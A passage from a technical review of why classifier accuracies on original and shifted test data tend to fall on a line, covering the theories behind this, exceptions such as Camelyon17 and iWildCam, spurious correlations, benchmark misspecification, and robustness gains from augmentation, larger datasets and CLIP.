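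The theoretical line passes through 50% on both axes, which is the accuracy of guessing with two classes. Some lines measured on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, similarly pass close to 10% on both axes. Baek and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10.1, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, maps 10% on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%. Their lines for CIFAR-10.2, fog and snow come within half a point of 10%. The slope therefore nearly determines the whole line for these shifts, much as it does in the theorem.

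### The shift must not depend on the model

The argument depends on the assumption that Δ is independent of θ. A classifier trained only on data from D satisfies this assumption because those data contain no information about a direction chosen at random later. An attacker who knows the model can instead choose Δ to point along θ. The product in the last term would then be 1 instead of about 1/√d, and the deviation in the simulation would be nearly 16 on the probit scale.

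Extra training data can also break the independence if it resembles the shifted data. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a related third source to their simulation, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the models fell roughly on a separate line. But *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, all lay on the same accuracy line despite being pretrained on different data.

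Real shifts are not drawn at random, so for photographs the theorem only makes it plausible that the models' accuracies will fall on a line when the shift was not designed to target the models and its direction is unrelated to what they have learned.

### Noise that breaks the line

The theorem also assumes that the data vary equally in every direction, which photographs do not. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors, so pictures differ a lot in their broad patterns of light and dark and much less in pixel-to-pixel detail. A covariance matrix Σ records how much the data vary in each direction. If the shift adds plain Gaussian noise of variance τ² to every pixel, the ratio of the two probits becomes

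$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

The models lie on one line only if this ratio is the same for all of them, and for arbitrary classifiers that requires Σ to be equal in all directions.

In an invented example, one classifier relies on a broad pattern with a class mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another relies on a fine detail with a class mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have an ID accuracy of 84%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%. If the noise is instead proportional to the data's variation (0.5 for the broad pattern and 0.05 for the detail), both accuracies fall to 81%.

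Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. They added plain Gaussian noise to the test images, then repeated the test with noise of similar strength whose covariance matched that of the images. R² was 0.44 with the plain noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because it confirmed a prediction that matching the covariance would largely restore the line. But it is one experiment on one dataset, and 0.93 is well below the 0.99 they measured for artificial fog.

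They also noticed that many corruptions give straighter plots on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but did not explain why. They acknowledged that their model cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line.

### One curve for each set of features

The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can survive unequal changes in covariance. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied linear models trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Their main theorem assumes that the training data vary equally in every direction they occupy, but the shifted data need not. They proved that, as the dimension grows, the OOD error rate depends only on the ID error rate, regardless of the amount of training data, the label noise, the loss function or the strength of the penalty.

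The reason is that training always produces a multiple of the true weights plus random noise, so the models differ only in the mixture. If the shifted data contain no directions that were absent from training, the error rates e and e′ satisfy

$$\tan(\pi e') = c\,\tan(\pi e)$$

The constant c is above 1 when the new data give more weight to features that the model learned badly. With c = 2, an error of 5% becomes about 10% and one of 10% becomes about 18%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with a slope of 1, on a scale very similar to the probit scale.

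The result depends on measuring the error rate. When performance is measured by logistic or hinge loss, two common training objectives, a model that does better on the ID data can do worse on the shifted data even in this simple setting. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise choosing models by validation error rather than validation loss.

Their theory also predicts a different curve for each set of features. They trained several networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then tested them on a harder collection of digits. The designs followed different curves, and the theory fitted all of them reasonably well except ResNet-50. This makes the results on ImageNetV2 and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets harder to understand, because networks of very different designs share one line there.

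### Models that get the same pictures right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) define the dominance probability as the share of images that a less accurate model classifies correctly and a more accurate one gets wrong. Their approach doesn't require a description of the data or of how the models work. If two models with 75% accuracy made independent mistakes, the dominance probability would be about 19%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

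Suppose it is exactly zero, and three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The middle model then gets every picture right that the weakest does, plus another 10% of the pictures, and the best model adds a further 10%. If these two groups grow or shrink by the same factor on new data, the three models lie on a line. If one group grows to 12% and the other shrinks to 8%, the middle model is two percentage points off the line through the other two.

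In general, let the ID accuracies be a₁ < a₂ < a₃, and suppose that the share of each such group can shrink by at most a fraction δ₁ or grow by at most a fraction δ₂. The distance r of the middle model from the line then satisfies

$$r \le \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(a_3-a_2)(a_2-a_1)}{a_3-a_1}$$

The full version has further terms for small absolute changes.

Both conditions are necessary. If the two groups change from 10% each to 40% and 0%, the accuracies can become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. If the models make independent mistakes, a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can put the middle model 16 points off the line.

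From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the groups shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, apart from absolute changes of less than a percentage point. Mania and Sra calculate that if the dominance probability is at most 5%, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must lie within 4.2 points of some line. All 66 real models are much closer than that, within one point of the line fitted on the probit scale. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare groups became up to 2.7 times as common, so the guarantee is weak, but the measured accuracies still lie very close to a line.

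The theory therefore explains why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to one. It also does not single out the probit scale. On the ImageNetV2 results, a line with one bend in raw percentages fits almost as well as a line on the probit scale, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. Measuring how the groups change requires labels for the new pictures, so the conditions cannot be used to predict whether a line will appear. Mania and Sra also leave open whether the models resemble one another because of their training data, their designs or something else.

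### Disagreement in random-features models

None of these results explains why agreement should follow a line, let alone the same line as accuracy. The first theory of agreement builds on *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), which studied two-layer networks that predict a number instead of a class. The first layer is random, and only the second is trained. That paper proved that ID and OOD errors follow an exact line as the number of excess parameters changes, if training uses no ridge penalty.

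*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, by Lee, Moniri and colleagues, extends this to disagreement, defined as the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. The inputs are Gaussian, with a different covariance at test time, and the number of training examples, the number of input dimensions and the width of the network all grow in proportion. For networks with more random features than training examples and no ridge penalty, the disagreement on a dataset has the form

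$$\mathrm{Dis} = u\,c + k$$

where u depends on the width of the network, and c and k do not. Only c and k differ between the ID and OOD data. As the width varies, u changes by the same amount for both, so the disagreements follow a line with slope c_OOD/c_ID. The error has the same form and the same slope, but its constants differ, so the two lines can have different intercepts.

The difference is easiest to see in very wide networks trained on the same examples. Differences between their random first layers no longer affect their predictions, so the networks make identical predictions and their disagreement is zero on both datasets. They still make errors because the training examples are limited and noisy. The disagreement line therefore passes through the origin, but the error line doesn't have to.

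The pattern also depends on how the two networks differ:

| Condition | Relation between ID and OOD disagreement |
|---|---|
| Different random features, no ridge penalty | Exact line |
| Different random features, ridge penalty | Approximate line |
| Same random features, different training examples | No line |
| Fewer random features than training examples | No line |

Lee and colleagues then trained such models on real images. Disagreement followed a line on CIFAR-10-C, on a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet, and on the tissue images of Camelyon17. The errors did not follow a clear line, especially on the last two datasets. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which disagreement cannot reveal because it is calculated without labels.

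That is a problem for anyone who uses a straight agreement plot as evidence about accuracy. It also differs from Baek and colleagues' results for ordinary neural networks, whose agreements on Camelyon17 were as scattered as their accuracies. The random-features theory gets the slope right but does not reproduce the matching intercept or the scatter in agreement that signals unpredictable accuracy, both of which make the method useful for networks.

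### Agreement between linear classifiers

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter returned to classification in 2025, with Gaussian data like those of Miller and colleagues. They represent a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier w* and a random vector ε perpendicular to it:

$$w = a\,w^* + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

Training moves a from 0 towards 1. In simulations, classifiers trained by gradient descent gave the same accuracy and agreement trends as these mixtures.

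If the shift only rescales the class mean or the noise, it multiplies every classifier's probit by the same number m, and the accuracies lie exactly on a line. The agreement of two classifiers depends on their accuracies and on their similarity ρ, the cosine of the angle between their weights after adjusting for the covariance of the data. Whether agreement follows the accuracy line depends on ρ.

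The next table works this out for invented pairs. Both classifiers have an ID accuracy of 84.1%, and m is 0.6, so both have an OOD accuracy of 72.6%.

| Similarity ρ | ID agreement (%) | OOD agreement (%) | OOD agreement on the accuracy line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 75.8 |

A similarity of 0.3 puts the pair almost exactly on the accuracy line. More similar pairs agree too much on the shifted data, and less similar pairs agree too little. As the shift grows, the range of suitable similarities narrows and moves towards zero.

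When the data vary equally in all directions, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the similarity is close to the product of their values of a. This can be written in terms of accuracy:

$$\rho \approx \frac{x_1 x_2}{x_*^2}$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the probits of the two ID accuracies, and x_* is the probit of the best possible accuracy. For the pairs in the table, a similarity of 0.3 requires a best possible accuracy of about 97%. If the best possible accuracy were 90%, the similarity would be about 0.6, which is too high.

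The two lines therefore match when the task is learnable to high accuracy, the shift is moderate, and the data vary in many directions. If a few directions contain most of the variation, the similarities scatter widely and so do the agreements.

The paper also considers the risk that agreements fall on a line when accuracies do not. It proves that if the collection includes a very accurate classifier, then any classifier that falls below the accuracy line adds a deviation of nearly the same size to the agreement of some pair. Intuitively, agreement with a nearly perfect classifier is almost the same as accuracy.

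The theorem does not quite establish Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter's conclusion that such false reassurance cannot occur in their setting. It bounds only one of three parts that add up to the total deviation, and the other two, which come from the rescaling and from changes in covariance, could in principle cancel it.

They tested their conditions with linear classifiers on CLIP features, using the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. On six of them, accuracy followed a line more closely than agreement did. These are three of the six, with fog for comparison:

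| Corruption | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the six failures, most of the variation in the CLIP features lay in fewer directions, as the theory predicts. These failures are fairly harmless in practice, because they would lead someone to reject a usable estimate rather than trust a bad one.

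The theory does not cover what happens to the slopes when the trends are weak. On iWildCam, for example, Baek and colleagues measured a slope of 0.700 for accuracy and 0.411 for agreement. Some of the theory's conditions also come from numerical searches rather than proofs.

### Why neural networks and not other learners?

In the original experiments, the agreement line matched the accuracy line in both slope and intercept only for neural networks. According to the 2025 theory, the match may depend on how similar the classifiers in a collection are, and neural networks may happen to be suitably similar. Linear classifiers trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels probably fail two of the theory's conditions, because even the best is far below 97% accuracy and a few broad patterns account for most of the variation in the pixels. On CLIP features, where linear classifiers do much better, the lines match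 for most corruptions.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the similarities of the learners that failed. The theory also does not cover nearest neighbors, random forests or AdaBoost, which have no single list of weights to compare. Random-features models fit the older theory better. On some shifts their agreement line had nearly the right slope, as Lee and colleagues' theorem would predict.

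The 2025 theory does not easily explain why the agreement between checkpoints of one ResNet gave a line close to the accuracy line. In that theory, two classifiers are moderately similar because each starts from its own random weights. Checkpoints from a single training run share their starting weights, so in the linear model their random parts would be identical and they would agree too much. Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network also changes its features as it trains. This may make its checkpoints differ enough, but none of these theories includes that process.

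## When does the line break or slope downward?

ID accuracy can fail to predict OOD accuracy in two ways. Models with equal ID accuracy may differ widely on the shifted data, so no line fits, or models with better ID accuracy may do worse on the shifted data, so the line slopes downward. Some exceptions are artificial, such as plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 or the bend that filtering causes in the ImageNet-A results. Others come from hospitals and wildlife cameras, where people have practical reasons to use a classifier on data from a new source.

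### Camelyon17

Each image in Camelyon17-WILDS is a small patch of lymph node tissue from a breast cancer patient, and the OOD images come from a new hospital. They look different mainly because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. When Miller and colleagues trained networks and random-features models on this task, the models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

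They then changed the training in several ways to see whether a line would appear.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best score on ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best score on OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Color jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Random variation between training runs is not the main cause of the scatter, since averaging ten standard runs of each model did not change R². Pretraining on ImageNet did not help either. Color jitter, which randomly alters the colors of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy and removed much of the scatter. Staining differences therefore probably account for a large part of the problem. The size of that part is unclear because all the models trained with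 color jitter had high ID accuracy, and weaker ones might not have followed the same trend. Stopping training at the best ID score also helped a lot, but Miller and colleagues do not explain why.

The patches also come from few slides, 50 in the whole dataset and only ten in the OOD test set. A model that misreads one slide may therefore get a large share of the test set wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, using only airplanes and cats. They built test sets of 10,000 pictures by repeatedly altering a smaller set of originals. R² was 0.66 with very few originals per class and 0.94 with many. Building the training set this way had less effect, with an R² of 0.89 from just two originals per class. Near-duplicates in a test set can produce this kind of scatter, but the experiment does not measure how much of it they cause on Camelyon17.

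### Two ways to split iWildCam

On iWildCam, the fit depends on how the photographs are divided. Version 1.0 of the dataset randomly assigned photographs from the training cameras to the training set or the ID test set. Because wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts, some ID test photographs showed the same animal in the same place as a training photograph taken moments before or after. Version 2.0 divides them by date. In both versions, the OOD photographs come from new cameras.

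Miller and colleagues' main results for iWildCam come from version 2.0. On version 1.0, they found a far weaker relation between ID and OOD scores. The pretrained networks had similar, high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so they formed an almost vertical line. A few training details also differed between the two experiments, but the team is confident that the different data split is the main cause.

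A network can do well on the random split partly by memorizing its training images, which doesn't help it classify images from a new camera. This is a problem with the ID test rather than the shift, and a better split fixes much of it. Some near-duplicates remain in version 2.0, especially empty frames from the same camera, and they may be one reason its results still fit a line only loosely.

### A cue that reverses

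A downward slope usually involves a spurious correlation, in which a feature helps on the ID data but misleads on the shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. If most of the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, the classifier can do well by using the ground to tell the animals apart.

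Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures in both datasets. The ground gives the right answer for 95% of the ID pictures but only 10% of the new ones, where most of the cows stand on sand. A model that goes by the ground on a random share q of the pictures, and by shape on the rest, has these accuracies:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 0.80 + 0.15\,q, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 0.80 - 0.70\,q$$

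| Share judged by the ground | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 45 |
| 1 | 95 | 10 |

Every point gained on the ID data costs nearly five points on the new data.

The slope becomes positive again if the ground is still right for 85% of the new pictures. The ground is then a worse cue than before but still better than shape, so relying on it more raises accuracy on both datasets. The slope can also be positive when the cue reverses. If every model judges a fifth of the pictures by the ground, and the models differ only in how well they recognize shapes, improving shape recognition from 70% to 90% raises both accuracies by 16 points. Real models differ both in how much they rely on the ground and in how well they recognize shapes, so the slope depends partly on which models the researchers include.

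### Inverse correlations in real datasets

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes because of their choice of models. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds per network. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although their ID accuracies differed only slightly.

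To cover a wider range, they also trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with a penalty on copies that rely on the same features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here h is the list of features that the fixed layers compute from picture x, and g_i(h) is copy i's highest class score. The gradient ∇g_i shows which features most affect that score, so the penalty is large when two copies are sensitive to the same features. Among these copies, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which made the downward slope much easier to see.

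A large study by Wenzel and colleagues, also from 2022, had found rising lines, vertical lines, horizontal lines and shapeless clouds, but no downward slopes. Teney and colleagues reproduced the vertical line with their own data by keeping only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks in one plot. The downward slopes then disappeared. They add that a study cannot find a trade-off if it discards every model whose ID accuracy is below the best.

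They then looked at five more datasets, scoring models after every pass through the training data.

| Data | What changes | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The link between bird type and background reverses | Clear trade-off |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Online comments | Score counts only the worst-served group | Trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
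| Yearbook portraits | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records | Time period | Mostly positive |

A cue can cause a trade-off without reversing. Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error but raises the OOD error if the feature's noise level changes enough. For example, take a target with a variance of 1 and a single feature that equals the target plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The best weight for the feature, 0.8, gives an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for always guessing the mean. If the noise variance rises to 2 in the new data, the same weight gives an error of 1.32, which is worse than guessing the mean.

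These results show that inverse correlations occur, but not that they are common. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset built to have this problem, and the clearest downward slopes on Camelyon17 come from an unusual training method. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of inverse correlations is hard to estimate. Their criticism also doesn't apply to all of the earlier work. Miller and colleagues scored ResNets after every pass through CIFAR-10 and FMoW-WILDS. Similar variation exposed the downward slopes on Camelyon17, but these networks stayed on the rising line.

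### Label noise and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can also contribute to a downward slope, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. A large network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Because the relevant features point to the right label, the network can fit a wrong label only by recognizing the picture from irrelevant details, called nuisance features. Relying on these details may do little harm to accuracy on ID data, but a shift that changes them can change the network's predictions.

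Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x. The shift adds a random amount δ to the nuisance features only, with average ν. If m nuisance features have nonzero weights, the theorem requires three things:

- Each of those m weights has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against the weights, so that −Σ wᵢνᵢ is at least γ Σ|wᵢ|.
- No picture on the positive side has a margin w·x above some value C, which is at most τγm.

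The probability that the shift flips a positive answer is then at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

where σ limits how much each component of δ varies. With the invented values τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100.

When a fixed share of the labels is wrong, more training data can lower OOD accuracy because the model has more wrong labels to memorize. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features and flipped 20% of the training labels. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Without the flipped labels, larger training sets raised both.

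The second condition is the most demanding. In the simulation, the researchers set the average shift in the nuisance features to point opposite to the trained classifier's weights, which resembles an attack more than a change of camera. This choice also violates the independence between shift and model that produces the line in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian theory. In Sanyal and colleagues' results, the inverse relation appears when the shift is within 45 degrees of the worst direction and gradually gives way to a rising line as the angle approaches 90, although they argue that a slight misalignment is enough. A random direction in 299 dimensions is typically about 87 degrees from any given direction.

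The image experiments do not tailor the shift to the trained model. One used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with colors added. The network had to tell digits below five from the rest, and color predicted the label less reliably in the test set than in training. Among networks that fitted every training label, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when label noise was low and moved in opposite directions when it was high.

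The other experiment used about 400 networks and five classes of satellite images from FMoW. The researchers paired classes with regions of the world so that 90% of the training images followed the pairing, and they corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relation was positive with correct labels, and weaker but still positive for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. With noisy labels but no pairing of class and region, there was almost no relation.

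In this experiment, the slope was negative only when the spurious correlation, the label noise and complete memorization were all present. The noise was also extreme, far above even the 12% of ImageNet validation labels that Volkov and colleagues judged wrong.

### Are benchmarks with a line misspecified?

If networks rely on spurious correlations, training methods designed to prevent this should do better on shifted data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the specialized methods.

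Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when these conditions hold. They therefore argue that a benchmark that shows the line is misspecified as a test of methods for removing spurious correlations. Using every correlation in the training data still improves accuracy on such a benchmark, as it does in the cow example when the ground still predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. They audited leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most showed the line.

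(Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for nearly the opposite case, in which the usual training objective conflicts with OOD accuracy and the slope is negative.)

Other work reached similar conclusions. *Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that researchers found ordinary training hard to beat mainly on datasets where the pictures change but their relation to the labels does not. Where that relation differed between sources, giving the model information about the source improved on ordinary training. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about texts. Some OOD test sets were worse than a simple ID test at exposing known shortcuts, partly because the shortcuts worked on the OOD data too.

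Specialized methods improve accuracy when a simple cue shifts strongly, but the gain can be small. On colored MNIST digits, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that with 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% OOD accuracy and the best specialized method reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90.0% and 91.5%.

A rising line can also hide a problem in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to find OOD pictures on which the usual relation fails. In one test, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 overall, but the pattern broke down on a subset of about 16% of the pictures. On some benchmarks, higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy on a subset containing more than half of the OOD pictures.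 A search like this would find some such pictures by chance, so it matters more that the subsets are semantically coherent.

The argument about misspecified benchmarks is convincing for its narrow purpose, with two reservations. First, a benchmark with no line is not necessarily a good test of spurious correlations, since near-duplicates probably weakened the line on version 1.0 of iWildCam. Second, removing a cue can help even when the line rises. In the cow example, models that all judge a fifth of the pictures by the ground follow a rising line, yet a model with 80% shape accuracy would gain 14 points on the new data by ignoring the ground. An audit can miss this benefit if its models are too similar.

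### How common are the exceptions?

The evidence that the line is the normal pattern comes from the many shifts where Miller and colleagues found it. One of these shifts involves estimating the position and orientation of objects in rendered images instead of classifying them, and R² was 0.975 across 39 networks. Wenzel and colleagues concluded from their own results that people who want robust models should mainly try to reduce ID error.

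But many of those shifts are variations on CIFAR-10, and nobody chose them to represent the settings where people use classifiers. Results on the application datasets in WILDS are more mixed. The line is tight for satellite and cell images, looser for wildlife cameras and absent for tissue from a new hospital. The claim that the line holds on most benchmarks is therefore well supported, but extending it to most shifts met in practice is still a guess. A rising line is a reasonable expectation for a new photograph collection much like the old one, but a much riskier assumption when equipment, staining or the link between background and label may have changed.

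### What to check before choosing a model by ID accuracy

First, the ID test pictures should not share a burst, slide or patient with the training pictures. The test on the new source should also include many independent cameras or patients, because thousands of patches from ten slides contain much less information than the same number of independent patches.

After labeling a small sample from the new source, users should score several models on it, including earlier checkpoints and models slightly below the best ID accuracy. Comparing only the top few could miss a trade-off between ID accuracy and accuracy on the new source. Two models are easiest to compare on the same pictures, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pictures that exactly one of them gets right. If model A alone is right on 28 of 400 pictures and model B alone on 12, A leads by four percentage points,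 with a 95% margin of error of about three points.

Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can label images without that cue and measure the model's accuracy on them. Stanford HAI describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis. Such a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, so models should be compared by their accuracy on X-rays without tubes.

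It also helps to check training accuracy, because a model that fits every label in a dataset known to contain errors has memorized those errors. Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment suggests comparing such a model with versions that stopped training earlier.

A model that does well on one new data source may not do well on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on several OOD tests after removing the effect of ID performance. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign could change from one model to another. *ODP-Bench* found that label-free estimates cannot replace labelled tests where spurious correlations are strong.

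## What raises a model above the line?

When accuracies follow a rising line, most improvements only move a model along it. Data augmentation seemed like a good way to raise a model above the line, and so give it effective robustness, because it brought large gains on ImageNet-C. In 2020, two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether those gains carry over to natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions carried over almost not at all to ImageNetV2. They computed effective robustness on both for each model with a robustness treatment or extra training data. The correlation was 0.24, so robustness to corruptions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to a few single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than the average over all of them, but training on those corruptions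 did not make models much more robust on newly collected photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested augmentation on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and there it clearly helped.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on photographs of the same classes (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 8.9 | 58.5 |
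| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by almost 11 points and left the error on photographs about the same, so better ID accuracy can't explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues analyzed the same network and measured its effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points. The two teams agree on this measurement but disagree about how far it generalizes.

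Texture may explain both results. These augmentations distort the texture that ImageNet-trained networks rely on, which pushes a network to use shape as well. That should help with renditions, noise and blur, which change texture or fine detail, but do little on ImageNetV2, whose photographs have the same kinds of texture as ImageNet's.

Two other datasets from Hendrycks and colleagues fit this explanation. One contains shopfronts in France, which differ from the training pictures in architecture but not in photographic texture. The standard network had an error of 56.7% on it. AugMix lowered the error to 55.4% and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, tests whether a network can name clothes whose size, visibility or viewing angle differs from the training pictures. The score is mean average precision, which suits pictures with several labels. A standard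 ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on ID pictures and 55.1 on shifted ones. AugMix raised both scores by between two and three points, about as expected from a generally better network.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a resounding validation of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given their own results on shopfront images. They also did not measure how much each network relied on texture, so the explanation is plausible but not directly tested. A gain on ImageNet-C is a fair reason to expect a gain on drawings or blurry photographs, but not on images from a new country.

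### Larger training sets

Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, trained with the help of JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million pictures, reached 1.1 points, which narrowed its drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT scored −0.2, although it was trained on about 300 times as many pictures as a standard ImageNet model.

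On ImageNet-R, pretraining on more data could add up to 29.1 points of effective robustness or almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, cut its error by only 1.1 points. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures cut the error from 57.5% to 24.2%. The Instagram collection is about 70 times larger, but it also contains renditions, and the researchers couldn't inspect it to check whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that network.

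Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet does not always change the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam they followed a clearly different one. The difference does not seem to depend only on whether ImageNet contains similar images. ImageNet has a great many animals and few if any satellite images, but it also has plenty of airplanes, cats and trucks, and pretraining on it still did not move models off the CIFAR-10 line.

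### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to rise well above the line on many natural shifts at once. Its image encoder g and text encoder h turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web with a contrastive loss, which makes the inner product ⟨g(x), h(s)⟩ large when caption s belongs to picture x and small otherwise.

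CLIP can then classify pictures without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the class whose caption matches best:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_j\; \langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$$

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists scores for a large version of CLIP. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 76.2%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. On ImageNetV2 it scores 70.1%, while the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts 64.2%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. CLIP's advantage is far larger on some other sets. It scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R, where ResNet-50 scores 36.1%, and 77.2% on ImageNet-A.

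### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in its captions, its loss, its written prompts, and the size and variety of its training set, and any of these could explain why it is above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, tests them one at a time. Size was already unlikely to be the cause, because training on less of ImageNet does not move models off the line.

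To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's labelled training pictures. The text contained the class name for 94% of them. They trained the same image network twice, once on the captions, as CLIP does, and once on the class labels. On most of the natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

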